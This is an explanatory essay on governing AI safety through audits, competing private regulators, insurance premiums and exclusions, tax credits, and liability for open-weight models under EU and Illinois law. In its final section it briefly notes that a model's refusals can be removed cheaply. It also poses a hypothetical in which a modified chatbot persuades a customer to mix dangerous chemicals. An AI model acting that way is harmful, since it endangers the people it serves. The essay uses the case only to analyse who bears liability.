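President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord. It may be useful if the auditors publish their findings, because customers could then compare the six companies. Otherwise, customers will learn only that an audit took place.

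### Regulators that compete for customers

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious role for private inspectors. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. He and Hadfield doubted that governments had the technical ability to keep up with AI, but did not trust companies to regulate themselves.

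In their scheme, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators compete by finding cheaper or better ways to reach the target. One might rely on constant automated monitoring, for example, and another on inspections. The government supervises the regulators and can take away their licences.

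The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose two regulators charge the same fee, but one requires safeguards that cost a developer $50 million a year and the other requires safeguards that cost $10 million. Choosing the lenient regulator saves the developer $40 million a year. If the government catches the lenient regulator and withdraws its licence, the developer must spend $100 million redoing its safety work. At a 10 per cent annual chance of this, the expected cost is $10 million a year, so the developer still prefers the lenient regulator. It would prefer the stricter one only if the chance exceeded 40 per cent.

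Experience with pollution suggests that this fear is realistic and that better rules can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less.

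The Illinois law provides only part of this protection. A developer cannot pay its auditor more for a favourable report, but it chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. This gives an auditor who wants to keep a large client a reason to be lenient.

Clark and Hadfield's scheme would do more than an ordinary audit because it would require every developer to meet the same minimum result, which would limit undercutting. It would work only if the government could measure that result. A regulator can count privacy breaches or dangerous medical answers. But for a catastrophe that has never happened, a safe developer and a lucky one have the same record of zero accidents, so the government would have to judge methods instead of results.

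### How an insurance premium could price safety

Liability addresses the condition that buyers bear the harm by making the seller, or a business that uses the product, pay damages, even if the victim was never a customer. But victims have to discover what happened, prove that the system caused it, and find a defendant who can pay. American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. Choi and colleagues' formula shows that setting damages too high can also delay useful systems.

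Insurance turns a possible future lawsuit into a cost today. Two AI developers, for example, might each face $50 million in claims after a serious accident. If the careful one has a 1 per cent chance of such an accident each year and the careless one has a 4 per cent chance, their expected annual claims are $500,000 and $2 million. If the insurer adds 25 per cent for expenses and profit, the premiums are $625,000 and $2.5 million.

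The careless developer would therefore save almost $1.9 million a year by becoming as safe as its rival, and would be willing to spend $1 million on safeguards to do so. The careful developer can offer lower prices. Customers no longer need to read safety reports, because the insurer has read them and its assessment is reflected in the price.

This works only if the insurer can tell the two developers apart, so good insurance and good audits depend on each other. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, and its customers are evenly split between the two types, it has to charge each about $1.56 million. The careful developer then pays two and a half times what its own risk justifies and may go uninsured, which leaves the insurer with the worst risks, much as in Akerlof's used-car market.

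### Insurers' exclusions and the first AI policies

Many insurers have so far preferred to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, began offering insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

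Insurers have little past data from which to estimate how often AI systems cause losses. They also worry about many customers making claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent annual chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20, so $200 million usually covers a year's claims. If all the businesses rely on the same model and one fault hits them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss in one year.

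An exclusion also gives a buyer useful information. A business that learns its ordinary policy no longer covers its chatbot has to bear the risk, buy special cover or choose a safer system. That may influence a manager more than a failing grade from a panel of professors. However, a small business may not read the exclusion until it makes a claim.

Some newer companies are trying to sell the missing cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched publicly in July 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which includes requirements for security, reliability and data handling. Auditors test an agent against the standard, and a company whose agent passes can buy insurance that takes the result into account, an arrangement close to the one in the premium example. The startup has a commercial interest in its standard's success, but an insurer that certifies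 bad agents also has to pay for their mistakes, which gives it a reason to be strict that ordinary auditors mostly lack.

These policies cover agents that leak a customer's data or give a wrong refund. Nobody has yet published enough claims data to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

### Losses too large for anyone to pay

A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a 0.1 per cent annual risk of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $2 million, because it can lose at most $2 billion. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would save society $50 million a year but the company only $1 million, so a company that considers only its own losses will not buy it.

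Insurance barely changes this. Insurers limit how much they will pay, and the premium for a policy with a limit of $500 million would reflect only half a per cent of the damage. Liability works better on large companies such as OpenAI, which have far more to lose than startups. But the losses from a serious engineered epidemic could exceed the value of any company, and after the worst disasters there might be no courts to award damages.

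Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and also contribute to a shared fund if damages from an accident at any reactor exceed that coverage. This gives each operator a reason to care about the safety of the others, though the law caps what the industry pays. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk that the developer took, and the developer would pay them while it still had the money. But juries would have to estimate the harm from a disaster that did not happen, and a catastrophe might occur without a smaller accident first.

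*Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes using taxes instead. They say that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Their plan includes a tax credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure products, and it would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. The customer incentive could help when outsiders bear the harm. In the earlier example of two equally useful assistants, the careless one could be up to $14 a month cheaper. A tax credit of more than $14 a month would make the safe one the better bargain even for a selfish buyer. The tax office would still have to know which assistant was safe, so the credit would also depend on reliable audits.

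### Who answers for an open model?

All four measures work most simply when one company controls the product. The EU's AI Act makes some allowance for open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. The Act exempts developers from both requirements if they publish the model's weights under a free licence, with information about its design and use. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training material.

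The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses one. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against attackers, whether or not they publish the weights. Europe therefore spares small open developers some paperwork but treats the most powerful open and closed models alike. Its threshold is a tenth of the one in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also covers open models, because it counts making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deploying it.

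These duties become harder to assign once somebody alters the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so somebody could make a model much more dangerous without taking on the developer's duties, although other laws might still apply.

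The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation even if they never bought it. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as if it had made the product. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

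Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model, a hobbyist removes its safeguards and posts the new version, and a shop uses that version in a chatbot, which persuades a customer to mix dangerous chemicals. The developer can argue that the hobbyist introduced the fault after release. The hobbyist may be anonymous or have no money. The customer will probably sue the shop, which is easy to find and earned money from the chatbot. A court might still blame the developer if it knew how easily people could remove the safeguards, but there are few precedents. If the shop had used a closed model, the developer would have been a much clearer target, unless its contract passed the cost back to the shop.

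Liability could lead honest businesses to choose models more carefully. A shop that expects to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to check where an open model came from, and its insurer can insist on an unaltered or certified version. The original developer is under less of that pressure because it earns nothing from most users. A closed developer's insurer can require it to monitor customers and fix faults, and can raise the premium if it stops. An open-weight developer's insurer has to price the risk from every copy at release, including copies that criminals will run without insurance.
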